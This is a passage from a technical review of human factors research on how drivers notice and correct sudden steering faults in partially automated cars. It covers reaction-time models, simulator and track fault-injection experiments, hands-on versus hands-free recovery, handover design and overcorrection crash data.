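A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a fault turns the car away from its lane at a steady rate, ω. After time t the car points ωt away from the correct direction, and the running total of that error is ½ωt². If the driver responds when the total reaches a threshold, A, the response comes at:

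t = √(2A / ω)

Drivers would then take twice as long to respond to a fault a quarter as strong. Full models also add random variation to explain why the same driver can respond at different times to the same fault.

Researchers first applied this idea to braking. Mole and colleagues describe work on silent failures of adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a distance from the car in front. Drivers braked later than when driving manually, and later still when the failure was less severe. Accumulation models reproduced both results whether researchers assumed that evidence builds up more slowly while the automation is driving or that drivers discount movement they expect the automation to produce. When Mole and colleagues wrote in 2020, nobody had yet used either version to explain how drivers steer after a silent failure.

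### Silent steering failures in a simulator

Mole and colleagues studied how the severity of a silent steering failure affects the driver's response. They recruited 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, of whom 17 had a UK driving licence. The simulator had a large screen and a gaming steering wheel but did not move. Each participant supervised an automated car at 8 m/s (18 mph) round bends with a radius of 80 m on a road 3 m wide.

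The participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel, which moved with the automation. At some point between 5 and 9 seconds into each 15-second trial, the car began to turn too much or too little for the bend. The simulator introduced the error smoothly over half a second to avoid an obvious jolt. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel, which gave them control immediately.

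Participants experienced four of the 28 failure conditions repeatedly, and the other 24 made the timing and severity of failures hard to predict. In half of the 192 trials, participants also counted target letters in a stream of spoken letters, a mental task that left their eyes free.

Participants took longer to react when they had more time before the car would leave the road. For each extra second, the average reaction time rose by about 0.64 s, and the time left when the driver took over rose by about 0.36 s. The table gives the averages this relationship predicts for the four repeated failures, without the listening task.

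| Steering error | Time until the car leaves the road | Average reaction time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.73 degrees per second | 2.23 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 1.20 degrees per second | 4.68 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 0.52 degrees per second | 7.12 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 0.30 degrees per second | 9.55 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

The results lie between what a fixed reaction time would produce, which is a constant third column, and what waiting until the car was a certain time from the edge would produce, which is a constant fourth column. Mole and colleagues suggest that evidence accumulation could explain this, because evidence of a small error takes longer to reach the threshold for responding. Motivation may also have played a part, since drivers were told only to keep the car within the road edges, and those facing a gentle drift had time to wait.

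The listening task made drivers take over about 0.1 s closer to the edge and made their timing roughly 10% more variable. These effects were small compared with the ordinary variation in people's responses. About 61% of that variation came from differences between trials by the same person, and 35% from differences between people. A driver who catches one fault quickly may therefore be slow to catch the next, and choosing only quick drivers would remove just part of the risk.

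### How hard the drivers steered

Drivers who took over later steered harder. Their first correction was usually a single large turn of the wheel, followed by smaller adjustments, and it peaked 0.64 s after they took control on average. Mole and colleagues found that its typical size followed a power law:

steering wheel angle ≈ 36° × T^(−0.85)

In a simulator at 18 mph, a driver with 2 seconds left before the car would leave the road turned the wheel about 20 degrees. A driver with 1 second left turned it about 36 degrees, and one with half a second left about 64 degrees. These angles apply only to that simulator and speed, and the same movements would have a much stronger effect on the highway.

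When drivers took over with the same time left, those doing the listening task steered about 12% less. But they also took over later, which required a larger correction, so the average steering angle hardly changed. Comparing only the averages could therefore wrongly suggest that the task had no effect on steering.

### What the experiment predicts for real roads

Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate failures with new drivers. They counted a takeover as too late if less than 0.5 s remained before the car would leave its lane. For a failure that gave the driver 2 s, they predicted that 1.3% of cars would leave the lane, or 4.4% if the driver was also doing the listening task. For gentle failures that gave more than 4 s, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

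They call these estimates a lower bound on the real risk. There was no other traffic, and the participants had little to look at except the road. Every trial also contained some steering error, though sometimes a tiny one, whereas a Level 2 driver may travel thousands of miles without a serious one.

To show the possible effect of surprise, Mole and colleagues added 1 s to the response time, a figure they took from a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues that compared first and later takeovers. With this delay, they predicted that more than 75% of failures would end in a lane exit on both their motorway bend and their rural bend. Nearly all the drivers in the meta-analysis had a warning, so the 75% figure shows how sensitive the outcome is to delay and is not a measured failure rate.

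Other experiments support the concern about surprise and distraction. de Winter and colleagues describe a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed just before a curve while drivers were doing a task on an in-car screen. Every driver ran off the road. Mole and colleagues cite another experiment in which drivers reacted more slowly and less consistently to silent failures on straight roads than on curves, where the failure was more critical.

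Some features of the experiment could have made drivers slower than they would be in a real car. Mole and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel sideways acceleration, and that it left out vehicle sounds. Each failure began smoothly, so drivers did not feel the jerk at the wheel that a sudden fault might produce. The clock stopped only when drivers used the paddle, not when they resisted the wheel. Mole and colleagues excluded one participant who kept moving the wheel during automated driving, an action that could have overridden the system in many real cars.

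The missing motion probably matters most in a sharp swerve, when the driver would feel a strong sideways push. In the sharpest repeated failure, the simulated car turned at about the same rate as a real car would in a 3.1 m/s² swerve at 70 mph, but the simulated car's sideways acceleration was only 0.8 m/s². On the highway, a driver who took the same 1.1 s to react would act just after the car crossed the lane line, even if the fault took half a second to build up. The stronger push might produce a faster response, but this experiment cannot show how much faster.

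The fitted relationship also cannot predict reaction times for the sharpest highway faults. The most severe failure Mole and colleagues tested left drivers 2.23 s, while their rural example leaves only 1.6 s. Extending the line to still shorter times would predict an instant reaction when about half a second was available, which is impossible.

A newer driver model does not fill this gap. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, simulate drivers with limited perception and speed of action. The delay between a decision and the resulting action can vary from 0 to 2 s, and they update their estimate of it from the driver's actions. They tested the model with 41 people in a simulator at 100 km/h. The car warned each driver about roadworks ahead, and pressing the brake switched off the automation.

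The idea of a changing delay could be useful for steering faults, but the current model covers only the seconds after the driver has taken over. It also assumes that drivers know their own car's position and direction almost exactly and are uncertain only about other vehicles. But in a silent steering failure, the driver's main difficulty is noticing that their own car has started to go off course.

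### Which times apply to a sudden steering error

The gust and silent-failure experiments are the most relevant to a sudden steering error. The response times in the gust experiments apply to a driver who is holding the wheel and feels a jolt, and they are close to a best case. An attentive driver who has to recognise a silent fault would more realistically take about 1 to 2 s, and surprise or distraction could add another second or more.

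| Event | Time | Does it apply to a sudden steering error? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request, mostly in simulators (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s on average; averages for different conditions range from 0.69 to 19.79 s | No. The driver usually has a warning and several seconds to respond. |
| Alert during road tests (Favarò and colleagues) | 0.83 to 3.10 s, depending on the manufacturer | Only to a fault that the car announces. The drivers were trained, and the time to notice the fault is missing. |
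| Visible hazard in manual driving (TRL) | At least 0.75 s; most drivers by 1.5 s | Partly. It suits an attentive driver who sees the error before feeling it. |
| Crosswind gust in manual driving (Cioffi and colleagues) | First action after about 0.25 s; strongest correction at 0.75 to 0.90 s | Yes, as a best case for a driver who is already steering and expects a disturbance. |
| Sharp silent failure at 18 mph (Mole and colleagues) | About 1.1 s with 2.23 s available | Yes, for an attentive driver, but without the jolt of a highway swerve. |
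| Gentle silent failure at 18 mph (Mole and colleagues) | About 2.7 s with 4.68 s available | No. It is closer to a slow drift. |

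## Experiments that inject steering faults, with hands on and off the wheel

Researchers test whether drivers can recover from a steering error by deliberately making a car steer wrongly when the driver doesn't expect it. In road and track tests, attentive drivers almost always recovered, but most of the faults were mild or brief. Keeping even one hand on the wheel made recovery easier.

Reinelt and Lundquist (2006), in *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards*, ask how far the road wheels can depart from their intended angle before a driver loses control. They measure a fault by its size and duration. A large error that lasts a hundredth of a second may do less harm than a small one that continues until someone stops it.

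### How researchers stage a fault

The fault has to come as a surprise, because a driver who expects one will respond sooner. The engineering company fka used a cover story in the track tests for *Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022), from the German car industry association VDA. fka told participants that it was recording how people drive so that automated cars could imitate them. The person in the passenger seat was introduced as the data collector but was actually there to trigger the faults.

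After two practice laps, participants drove six laps of a course with a straight, a circle and a slalom. Faults occurred on the third and sixth laps. fka limited them to two per person so that participants would not start to expect them. It acknowledges that people are still more alert on a test track than on an ordinary drive.

A test on a public road also needs someone who can bring the car back under control. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, the BMW engineers Witt, Raisch and colleagues describe a car with driving-school pedals, extra mirrors and a row of switches beside the passenger seat. From that seat, a safety driver could start a drift, sound a warning, brake or grab the steering wheel. BMW's driving instructors had trained the safety drivers to control the car from there during violent manoeuvres.

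### What counts as a recovery

The simplest test is whether the car stays in its lane. On fka's track, a driver failed if the car touched a single cone. Anyone can judge this in any car, but the result depends on the car's position when the fault began. A driver who was already close to the cones may fail after moving sideways less than a driver who started in the middle of the lane and passed.

Researchers can instead measure peak deviation, the furthest the car moves sideways from its path. This gives a fairer comparison between drivers but is a weaker measure of danger, because the same deviation may be harmless on a wide road and cause a crash on a narrow one.

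Drivers' ratings of a fault are a poor substitute for either measure. fka asked participants to rate each fault on a scale developed by Neukum and Krüger, from 0 (nothing noticed) to 10 (uncontrollable). The two drivers who left their lane because of a fault rated it 2 and 5. In all ten cases rated "dangerous" (7 to 9), the driver had stayed in the lane.

Researchers also have to decide how many drivers must control a fault for it to pass. The European car industry's code of practice requires every driver in a sample of at least 20 to do so. According to Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, this result supports the conclusion that 85% of all drivers could control the fault.

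The 85% figure comes from probability. If a proportion p of drivers can control a fault, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all succeed is p²⁰. For p = 0.85, that chance is only about 4%, so 20 successes make it unlikely that the true proportion is lower. But a fault that one driver in 20 cannot control would still pass this 20-driver test about 36% of the time.

Under the ISO 26262 controllability grades, as VDA sets them out, C2 requires that more than 85% of average drivers be able to avoid harm, and C1 requires more than 99%. To demonstrate 99% with the usual 95% confidence, about 300 drivers would all have to succeed. A test in which all 20 drivers succeed can support a C2 grade but not C1, which carries more lenient safety requirements.

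### Why a hand on the wheel helps twice

Even a resting hand on the steering wheel opposes the fault from the moment it begins, before the driver notices it. With the added weight and stiffness of the arm, the same motor torque turns the wheel less. If nobody is holding the wheel, only friction and the tyres' tendency to straighten oppose the motor.

Drivers holding the wheel also feel through their hands that something is wrong. A hands-free driver lacks that cue and also has to reach for the wheel, which takes about 0.3 s according to the literature review in VDA's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023).

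Responding 0.3 s later can put the car out of its lane. Suppose a fault accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s² and the driver's correction accelerates it back at the same rate. If the driver responds after 0.7 s, the car moves 0.49 m. If reaching for the wheel delays the response to 1 s, the car moves 1 m, which is more than the 0.9 m lane margin. The real difference would be larger, because a driver already holding the wheel also resists its movement before responding.

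People who share the steering with the automation can also correct for much of a lasting error. In *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, Romano, Maggi and colleagues tested 16 people using lane keeping assistance with a misaligned camera. An error of 0.66 m in the system's estimate of the lane's position moved the car's average position by only about 0.1 m, and by up to 0.2 m for some drivers. The error was constant, so the drivers had time to get used to it.

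### Sudden torque at up to 110 km/h

Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, directly tested how hand position affects recovery. On a closed track, 61 people took part in tests of a 2015 Jeep Cherokee with a prototype Level 2 system, at up to 110 km/h. The researchers modified the system to imitate hands-free steering and applied unexpected torque. They found that recovery depended on the size of the torque, how quickly it built up and where the driver's hands were.

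With one hand on the wheel, drivers could recover from a torque of up to 1.7 Nm that built up at 5 Nm per second. Drivers with their hands off the wheel did significantly worse.

A torque of 1.7 Nm is well within a person's strength. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, a driver can hold it with a force of about 9 N at the rim, roughly the weight of a 0.9 kg bag. The UN rules described earlier allow an override force of up to 50 N. The torque takes 0.34 s to build up, so a driver with a hand resting on the wheel has time to feel the pull before it reaches full strength. A driver who starts to push back after a quarter of a second meets about three quarters of the full torque.

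The 1.7 Nm figure applies only to the car that Garbacik and colleagues tested. Power steering amplifies torque by different amounts across models, so the same torque could turn the road wheels further in a car with lighter steering.

### Why other comparisons find little difference

VDA's hands-off project reached a more favourable conclusion about hands-free driving. fka and its partners reviewed 58 publications, collected data on the road and ran four simulator experiments. They concluded that the option to drive hands-free does not lengthen drivers' response times if the car monitors where the driver is looking. Without such monitoring, their review found slightly slower and slightly poorer takeovers, based on evidence that includes the Jeep experiment.

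The first simulator experiment compared three groups of about 20 people, who drove hands-on, hands-free or manually. The automation reached its limits at roadworks, and again when a car ahead changed lanes and exposed an obstacle. Hands-free drivers took control as quickly as hands-on drivers. At the roadworks they kept a larger safety margin, with their shortest time to collision averaging 4.5 s, compared with 1.3 s for the hands-on group. Some hands-free drivers had seen the closed lane coming and moved over early.

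These events were not steering faults, which probably explains much of the disagreement with the Jeep experiment. The steering wheel does not jerk as the car approaches roadworks, so a driver holding it has no jerk to feel or resist. A hands-free driver who sees the closure ahead can also take hold of the wheel before needing to steer, whereas a sudden steering fault leaves no time to do so.

Holding the wheel also does little to help a driver who does not realise they need to act. Wiggerich asked 20 people to follow another car at 60 km/h in a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car in front swerved around a stationary dummy target. Three of the 20 hit it, compared with none of the 19 people who drove the same car manually. This difference was not statistically significant, but the Autopilot drivers came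 much closer to the target on average. Pipkorn and colleagues likewise found that drivers began to steer at similar times in response to a conflict ahead, whether or not their hands were on the wheel.

A hand on the wheel therefore helps most when the fault moves the wheel, and much less when the driver must recognise from the view ahead that the automation has failed to act.

### Hands-free drivers on the highway

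Witt and colleagues ran the BMW study on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, at a recommended speed of 65 to 70 mph. Earlier researchers had studied hands-free steering errors in simulators or, like Schneider and colleagues in 2022, on a test track. Eight of the 20 drivers in the BMW study regularly used Level 2 systems, and the other 12 had never used one. Each driver experienced two drifts towards the right shoulder, the first with an urgent takeover request and the second without warning.

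Videos of 18 drivers were available for analysis. Reaction times, measured from the start of the sideways movement, ranged from 417 to 1,435 ms. Drivers started to steer almost as soon as a hand reached the wheel. They reacted significantly faster with the warning, but previous experience with Level 2 automation made no significant difference.

The fixed order of the drifts probably makes the warning look less useful than it was. Every driver experienced the warned drift before the silent one, and people usually respond faster the second time, but the drivers were still slower without a warning. A first silent failure after months of trouble-free driving could take longer to correct than it did in the experiment.

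Witt and colleagues conclude that all the drivers could control both drifts. The safety driver never had to act before the driver did, nobody lost control, and there were no crashes or near misses. But several cars crossed the lane line with one wheel, and some drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver stepped in to stabilise the car.

The drivers therefore passed if recovery means steering back without a crash or a loss of control, but several failed if the car also has to stay in its lane. The cases in which a trained passenger helped stabilise the car are harder to classify, because nobody knows whether those drivers would have recovered alone, as they would have to in an ordinary car.

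The results also imply that the drifts were mild. A fault of 3 m/s² would have moved the car about 3.1 m sideways during the slowest reaction, which took 1,435 ms, and put it far more than one wheel's width over the line. If the car instead moved 1.2 m, its side would have been 0.3 m over the line. For that movement, and a correction between the strength of the fault and 3 m/s², the formula for peak displacement gives a fault of about 0.6 to 0.9 m/s².

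That is at most a third as strong as the 3 m/s² swerve in the earlier example. In the stronger swerve, some of BMW's drivers might have met the 0.55 s limit for staying in the lane, but the slowest would have missed it by a wide margin unless the stronger movement had made them react much faster.

The conditions favoured the drivers in other ways too:

- The safety driver started a drift only when the participant was paying attention.
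- The shoulder had to be free of vehicles and debris, and traffic was light.
- The car monitored the driver's gaze and gave a warning after 3 to 5 s of looking away.
- BMW based its hands-free feature on a production hands-on system, which drivers could override with a small movement of the wheel.

Many of the participants misunderstood their role. In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 said the system was responsible for the driving, and four believed it would always warn them early if they had to act. Yet all of them had grabbed the wheel and steered back. An attentive person who can see and feel the car moving sideways seems to respond regardless of who they think is responsible. Those beliefs could still matter on a longer drive if they lead people to stop watching.

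BMW later repeated the test with the car close to another object. Drivers reacted significantly faster when a collision was imminent than when they had room to spare. Drivers in the first test may therefore have delayed partly by choice, since drifting onto an empty shoulder was not urgent.

Simulated failures in bends have gone much worse. In a simulator experiment with 32 drivers, none could safely control a car whose partial automation reached its limits in a corner. Steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 s, partly because the drivers first had to put their hands on the wheel. The slowest was only about 0.3 s longer than the slowest in Phoenix. How much room the driver has and how sharply the car leaves its lane can matter more than a few tenths of a second in reaction time.

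### Faults with both hands on the wheel

Engineers have studied steering faults in manual driving for longer than they have studied hands-free systems. The manual-driving experiments show what drivers can do when they are already in control.

Neukum and colleagues studied superposition steering, in which a motor adds its own steering angle to the driver's. Drivers in such experiments generally begin to correct about 250 ms after the fault and finish within 1.5 s. Cioffi and colleagues found the same delay when a gust hit a lorry. Neukum and colleagues tested faults of up to 3 degrees at the tyres on a straight road. In Vilela and Barbosa's first car, an error of that size would produce a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s² at 70 mph if it lasted. That figure describes the largest fault tested and does not show how large a fault drivers could control.

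fka's steer-by-wire tests give more detail on results. The company recruited 168 people for six cars from different manufacturers and tested two faults in each car. Participants held the wheel with both hands and steered the car themselves. Experts had set the faults at a level they considered controllable in general (C0), and fka checked whether ordinary drivers agreed with them by staying between the cones.

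In nine of the 12 combinations of car and fault, every driver with valid data stayed in the lane. Two combinations failed because one driver in each touched a cone. Bad weather and technical problems left the remaining combination with only 15 valid runs. None of those drivers left the lane, but there were too few runs for a verdict.

One of the failures happened at 80 km/h, the highest speed in the tests. On a straight road, the fault steered the road wheels of a sport utility vehicle from side to side for 2.1 s, completing a cycle every 0.7 s. It disturbed the car's lateral acceleration by 1.6 m/s² on average, ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 m/s² across 24 drivers. Twenty-three of them stayed in their lane, which was 2.75 m wide, almost a metre narrower than a US highway lane.

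This fault was easier to survive than a lasting swerve of the same strength. Each push to one side lasted only 0.35 s before the steering reversed, and at 1.6 m/s² a car moves about 10 cm sideways in that time. If the same acceleration had continued in one direction, the car would have crossed a 0.9 m margin in about 1.1 s.

The same type of fault disturbed a compact car more, but all 28 of its drivers passed. The driver who failed in the sport utility vehicle showed no unusual reaction in the measurements. The car's width or a small difference in starting position could have decided the result.

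The other failure was a sudden change in torque at the steering wheel. In a slalom at 60 km/h, a change of 2.2 Nm lasted for 10 s, and one of 22 drivers hit a cone. In another car, all the drivers coped with a change of 1.5 Nm. The 1.7 Nm from the Jeep experiment lies between these values, but this may be a coincidence because the cars, speeds and manoeuvres differed.

Much larger torques caused no failures when they were short enough. In one car, the steering wheel kicked with 23.5 Nm for 10 ms and then lost its normal feel, and every driver stayed in the lane. Torque multiplied by time roughly measures the total push on the wheel. For the kick it is 0.24 Nm·s, a little over half of what a steady 1.7 Nm delivers in a quarter of a second. Electronics that cut off a fault within a few hundredths of a second can therefore make even a violent one manageable.

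fka's results may flatter ordinary drivers slightly. It excluded people who drove outside the speed range or hit cones unusually often on laps without a fault. This made it easier to blame the fault for any lane exit, but it may also have removed some of the people least able to recover. VDA's report warns against extending the results directly to higher speeds, because a car's response to steering changes as it goes faster.

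A steering error can help a car that is already sliding. In a simulator, 52 people drove round tight bends at 86 km/h, close to the limit of the tyres' grip. The simulator pushed the rear of the car outwards by up to 15 degrees, then added a one-second steering fault that initially reduced the car's rotation. When the car was sliding little or not at all, larger faults made it harder to control. In the most severe slides, the fault acted like the countersteering a skilled driver would apply, and the car sometimes became more stable. A car that swerves on a highway starts with good grip, so its driver can't expect this benefit.

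### How the faults compare

The table gives the sideways acceleration of each fault where possible. The figure for the Phoenix test is an estimate from the reaction times and the distance the cars moved. The acceleration produced by a given torque depends on the car.

| Experiment | Driver's hands | Size of the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix highways, 65 to 70 mph (Witt and colleagues) | Off the wheel | Roughly 0.6 to 0.9 m/s² | All steered back. Several crossed the line by one wheel, and the safety driver stabilised some cars. |
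| Straight track, 80 km/h (VDA) | Both on | 1.0 to 2.5 m/s², changing direction every 0.35 s | 23 of 24 stayed in a narrow lane. |
| Closed track, up to 110 km/h (Garbacik and colleagues) | One on | Up to 1.7 Nm, building at 5 Nm/s | Drivers could recover. Those with hands off did significantly worse. |
| Slalom, 60 km/h (VDA) | Both on | 2.2 Nm for 10 s | 21 of 22 stayed in the lane. |

None of these recoveries involved both a hands-free driver and a lasting swerve of 3 m/s² at highway speed. Drivers were already holding the wheel when the sharper faults in the table occurred, and the hands-free drivers in Phoenix faced a gentle drift.

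The researchers also did not deliberately distract anyone before a fault. Someone looking at a phone may miss the car's first movement and then has to look up, understand what is happening and find the wheel. If that adds 1 s to a 1 s response, a 0.9 m/s² fault would carry the car 1.8 m sideways before the driver began to steer, compared with 0.45 m for the attentive driver.

Traffic alongside would make a late response far more dangerous. The Phoenix drivers who put a wheel over the line had an empty shoulder beside them. BMW's follow-up suggests that people react faster when an object is nearby, but they would also have less room. They might also steer even harder, and some drivers had already overreacted with nothing beside them.

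## From the first correction to a stable car

A driver who reacts in time still has to adjust the steering several more times before the car runs straight again. Every driver in the BMW road test reacted, but some steered back so strongly that the safety driver had to steady the car.

The table shows the motion of a car that swerves at 3 m/s² from the centre of its lane at 70 mph. The driver responds after 0.55 s with an equally strong correction, just in time to stay in the lane, and then returns to the centre at a gentler 1 m/s². In the table, each steering change takes effect instantly, which makes recovery easier than it would be in a real car.

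| Time since the fault began | Distance from lane centre | Sideways speed | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 s | 0.45 m | 1.65 m/s outwards | Steer back firmly |
| 1.1 s | 0.9 m | None | Ease the wheel, but keep turning gently towards the centre |
| 2.0 s | 0.45 m | 0.95 m/s inwards | Turn the wheel slightly the other way |
| 3.0 s | 0 m | None | Straighten the wheel |

The driver's reaction takes up less than a fifth of the 3 seconds, and the car travels about 94 m in the full 3 seconds. A mistake at any later step can still take the car out of its lane.

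### The first steering movement

Drivers correct a car's path in short bursts. *Using naturalistic and driving simulator data to model driver responses* (Svärd, Markkula and colleagues, 2024) models each burst as a pulse in which the rate of steering rises and falls over about 0.4 s. In an emergency, drivers often make one large movement without adjusting it partway through, so recovery depends heavily on how well they judge its size at the start.

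Svärd and colleagues analysed 52 unintended drifts by drivers who were steering manually. Thirty-four came from everyday driving in Sweden, six from crashes and near-crashes in the United States, and 12 from a motorway simulator. In the simulator, the researchers rotated the view by 3 degrees while the driver was reading numbers from a display, so the car was heading off the road when the driver looked up. The car in the table also points about 3 degrees away from its lane when its driver responds.

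Many drivers began to steer before or as they looked back at the road. On average, the correction began 0.06 s before the driver looked up in the simulator, and 0.58 s after in the Swedish cars. Svärd and colleagues conclude that drivers can detect a drift with their peripheral vision. A driver glancing at a screen may therefore start to correct before having time to look up and study the road. But a few drivers on real roads took up to 3 s, possibly because they were sleepy.

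The size of the first correction depended mainly on the angle between the car and the lane, and grew roughly with the square of that angle. The acceleration needed to stop the sideways motion within a given distance also grows with the square of the angle, because it grows with the square of the car's sideways speed, which is proportional to the angle. At 70 mph, a car pointing 1 degree away from its lane needs 0.3 m/s² to stop moving sideways within half a metre. At 3 degrees it needs 2.7 m/s², nine times as much.

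Drivers seem to match their first steering movement to the correction required. The model accounts for 84% of the variation across all 52 drifts, but much of that comes from the contrast between gentle drifts on real roads and sharp ones in the simulator. A simpler linear version explains only 14% of the variation among the real-road drifts. Three drivers accounted for 90% of the Swedish cases.

A correction is harder to judge when the steering fault continues during it than when the car is only drifting. A 3 m/s² swerve turns the car at about 5.5 degrees per second, so an unopposed fault would turn it another 2.2 degrees during a 0.4 s steering pulse. A correction sized for a drift at the starting angle would then be too weak, so the driver would need a second one. If the automation switches off halfway through the pulse, the same movement may be too strong.

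### When the automation lets go

How a car hands over the steering affects how well the driver can correct a steering error. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two designs. In the first, the automation disengages when the driver's torque on the wheel exceeds a set threshold. In the second, known as haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both keep applying torque to the wheel.

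A low threshold lets the driver release the automation easily, but a resting hand or a bump in the road might also release it. If the threshold is high, the driver has to overpower the motor first, although the UN rules cap the force needed at 50 N.

Suddenly cutting the motor's torque can itself disturb the car. If the motor pulls left with 3 Nm and the driver pulls right with 5 Nm, the net torque is 2 Nm to the right. When the motor stops, the net torque jumps to 5 Nm, and the wheel turns further than the driver intended. Drivers take about a quarter of a second to respond to a jolt at the wheel, so they cannot ease off immediately. Gradually reducing the motor's torque would soften the jump but prolong the fault.

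If the automation keeps steering, the driver has to hold the wheel against it while guiding the car back. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, studied this kind of conflict with 16 people in a simulator at 70 mph. The drivers took over either when prompted by a message or, unprompted, after finishing a set number of searches on a laptop. In some trials the system then kept steering strongly towards the lane centre for 2 to 15 s.

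Against this strong steering, drivers who had taken over unprompted applied 46% more torque than those who had responded to the message. With weak or no assistance, the two groups hardly differed. The unprompted drivers were less willing to let the system guide them, and a driver who catches a silent failure always takes over unprompted. In this experiment, however, the automation was steering correctly and nobody was in a hurry, so a driver resisting a real fault would have better reason to push hard.

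Recordings from ordinary roads show how close together in time the driver's action and the release occur. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, most of them using the car manufacturer's own Level 2 system. Wang and Zhou reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

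In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median gap between the driver's first action and the disengagement was 0.08 s. Most of these systems seem to disengage quickly once the driver acts, but the figure combines braking with steering, and pressing the brake usually disengages them. It also does not show how the systems behave when the steering itself is faulty.

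### Interrupting a correct swerve

An easy override also lets drivers interrupt the automation when it is steering correctly. A sudden swerve around an obstacle can feel the same as a steering error, and a driver who pulls the wheel back may steer into the obstacle.

*Do you trust me?* (2023) tested this on a track with a car that appeared to drive itself while a researcher secretly steered it from the back seat. At about 45 mph, the vehicle ahead moved or braked to reveal a cardboard box, and the test car either braked or swerved around it at about 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²), almost the same as the 3 m/s² fault in the earlier examples.

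Only two of the 34 people with usable video intervened, one during a swerve and one during braking, both safely. The driver who intervened during the swerve reached for the wheel after 0.46 s but did not brake until 2.31 s, and steered only after the car had finished changing lanes. A steering fault of the same strength would have carried the car nearly 8 m sideways by the time the driver braked.

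These people had good reasons not to intervene. They could see the box, and the researchers had told them that they did not need to watch the road in this mode, as in a Level 3 car. Level 2 drivers might intervene more readily, but someone who has learned that the car swerves for good reasons could still hesitate when it swerves by mistake.

Interrupting automated emergency maneuvers has gone worse in simulators. *Do you trust me?* describes an experiment in which drivers had to take over during an automated emergency lane change, and they tended to leave the lane or hit the obstacle. In another experiment, people chose to interrupt automated emergency braking in 16 to 26% of cases, and some of these interventions led to collisions. A stiffer override would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also slow a driver who is correcting a real fault.

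### How overcorrection causes a crash

Overcorrection means steering back too far or for too long, so that the car heads out of the other side of its lane or starts to spin. In the example in the table, the car stops moving outwards after 1.1 s. If the driver holds the 3 m/s² correction for another half second before straightening the wheel, the car will be moving back across the lane at 1.5 m/s and will reach the opposite line in 0.95 s. To stop it before the line, the driver must start an equally strong correction the other way within 0.7 s.

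Holding the correction for an extra second is much worse. The car is then moving back at 3 m/s and is only 0.3 m from the opposite line. Even if the driver reverses the steering instantly, the car ends up 1.2 m over that line, in the next lane or in oncoming traffic.

Too large a steering angle can also use up the tyres' grip. At 70 mph, a quarter turn of the steering wheel in Vilela and Barbosa's first car requires about 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration, but the tyres can provide only 7.8 m/s² on a typical dry road. A 64-degree turn, the usual response in Mole and colleagues' slow simulator when half a second remained, would require 7.2 m/s². The front tyres turn the car quickly, and if the driver then reverses the wheel, the rear tyres may not have enough grip to stop the rotation, so the back slides out and the car spins. Once the car is travelling sideways, its wheels can dig into soft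 ground and tip it over.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated a crash on State Route 33 in California in which a sport utility vehicle ran onto the shoulder and the driver's correction sent it across the centreline. No automation was involved. The crash is relevant here only because a driver recovering from an automated steering error has to make the same kind of correction.

Spainhour and Mishra, in *Analysis of Fatal Run Off the Road Crashes Involving Overcorrection*, studied 579 fatal crashes on Florida state roads, mainly from 2000, in which a vehicle had left its lane for the shoulder or beyond. More than a quarter involved overcorrection. The vehicles that overcorrected ended up in different places:

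- About 36% crossed the whole road and left it on the opposite side.
- About 33% returned to a lane and then left the road again on the original side, often rotating and sometimes overturning.
- About 29% hit another vehicle on the road. In 37% of these collisions, the other vehicle was travelling in the opposite direction.

Alcohol was the most common main cause, followed by speed, inattention and fatigue. The causes other than speed suggest that the driver drifted gently off the road, noticed late and pulled the wheel back abruptly. A driver supervising an automated car could make the same mistake after losing attention.

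Startling the driver may make overcorrection more likely. Overcorrection was over 50% more common in fatal crashes where the road had rumble strips, the grooves that make a car shake and roar when it leaves its lane. Spainhour and Mishra suggest that the sudden noise and vibration may make some drivers panic. But the strips also prevent many crashes by waking drivers in time, and those drivers do not appear in the fatal crash data. The comparison cannot show that rumble strips cause overcorrection, but it is a reason to test whether an abrupt alarm or a jerk at the wheel has a similar effect.

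These figures cover fatal crashes, so they do not show how often drivers overcorrect and recover. Most of the vehicles also predated the widespread use of electronic stability control, which can prevent many spins but does not stop a car from crossing into the next lane without sliding.

### When the steering feels unfamiliar

A driver may also misjudge the correction because the car responds differently from the last time they steered it. Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested this at Stanford University in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016). According to Stanford's account of the experiment, *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016), 22 people drove a short track course with a straight and a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start after each run.

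After four normal runs, the researchers changed the steering for ten runs and then restored it for six. In one version they cut the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so turning the steering wheel 15 degrees turned the front wheels 7.5 degrees instead of 1. This imitated the more sensitive steering of a car at higher speed. Nobody left the course, but the drivers turned the wheel too much or too little and wobbled through the lane change, even though they knew the steering was different and could try it out on the straight. They had to adjust again when the normal steering returned.

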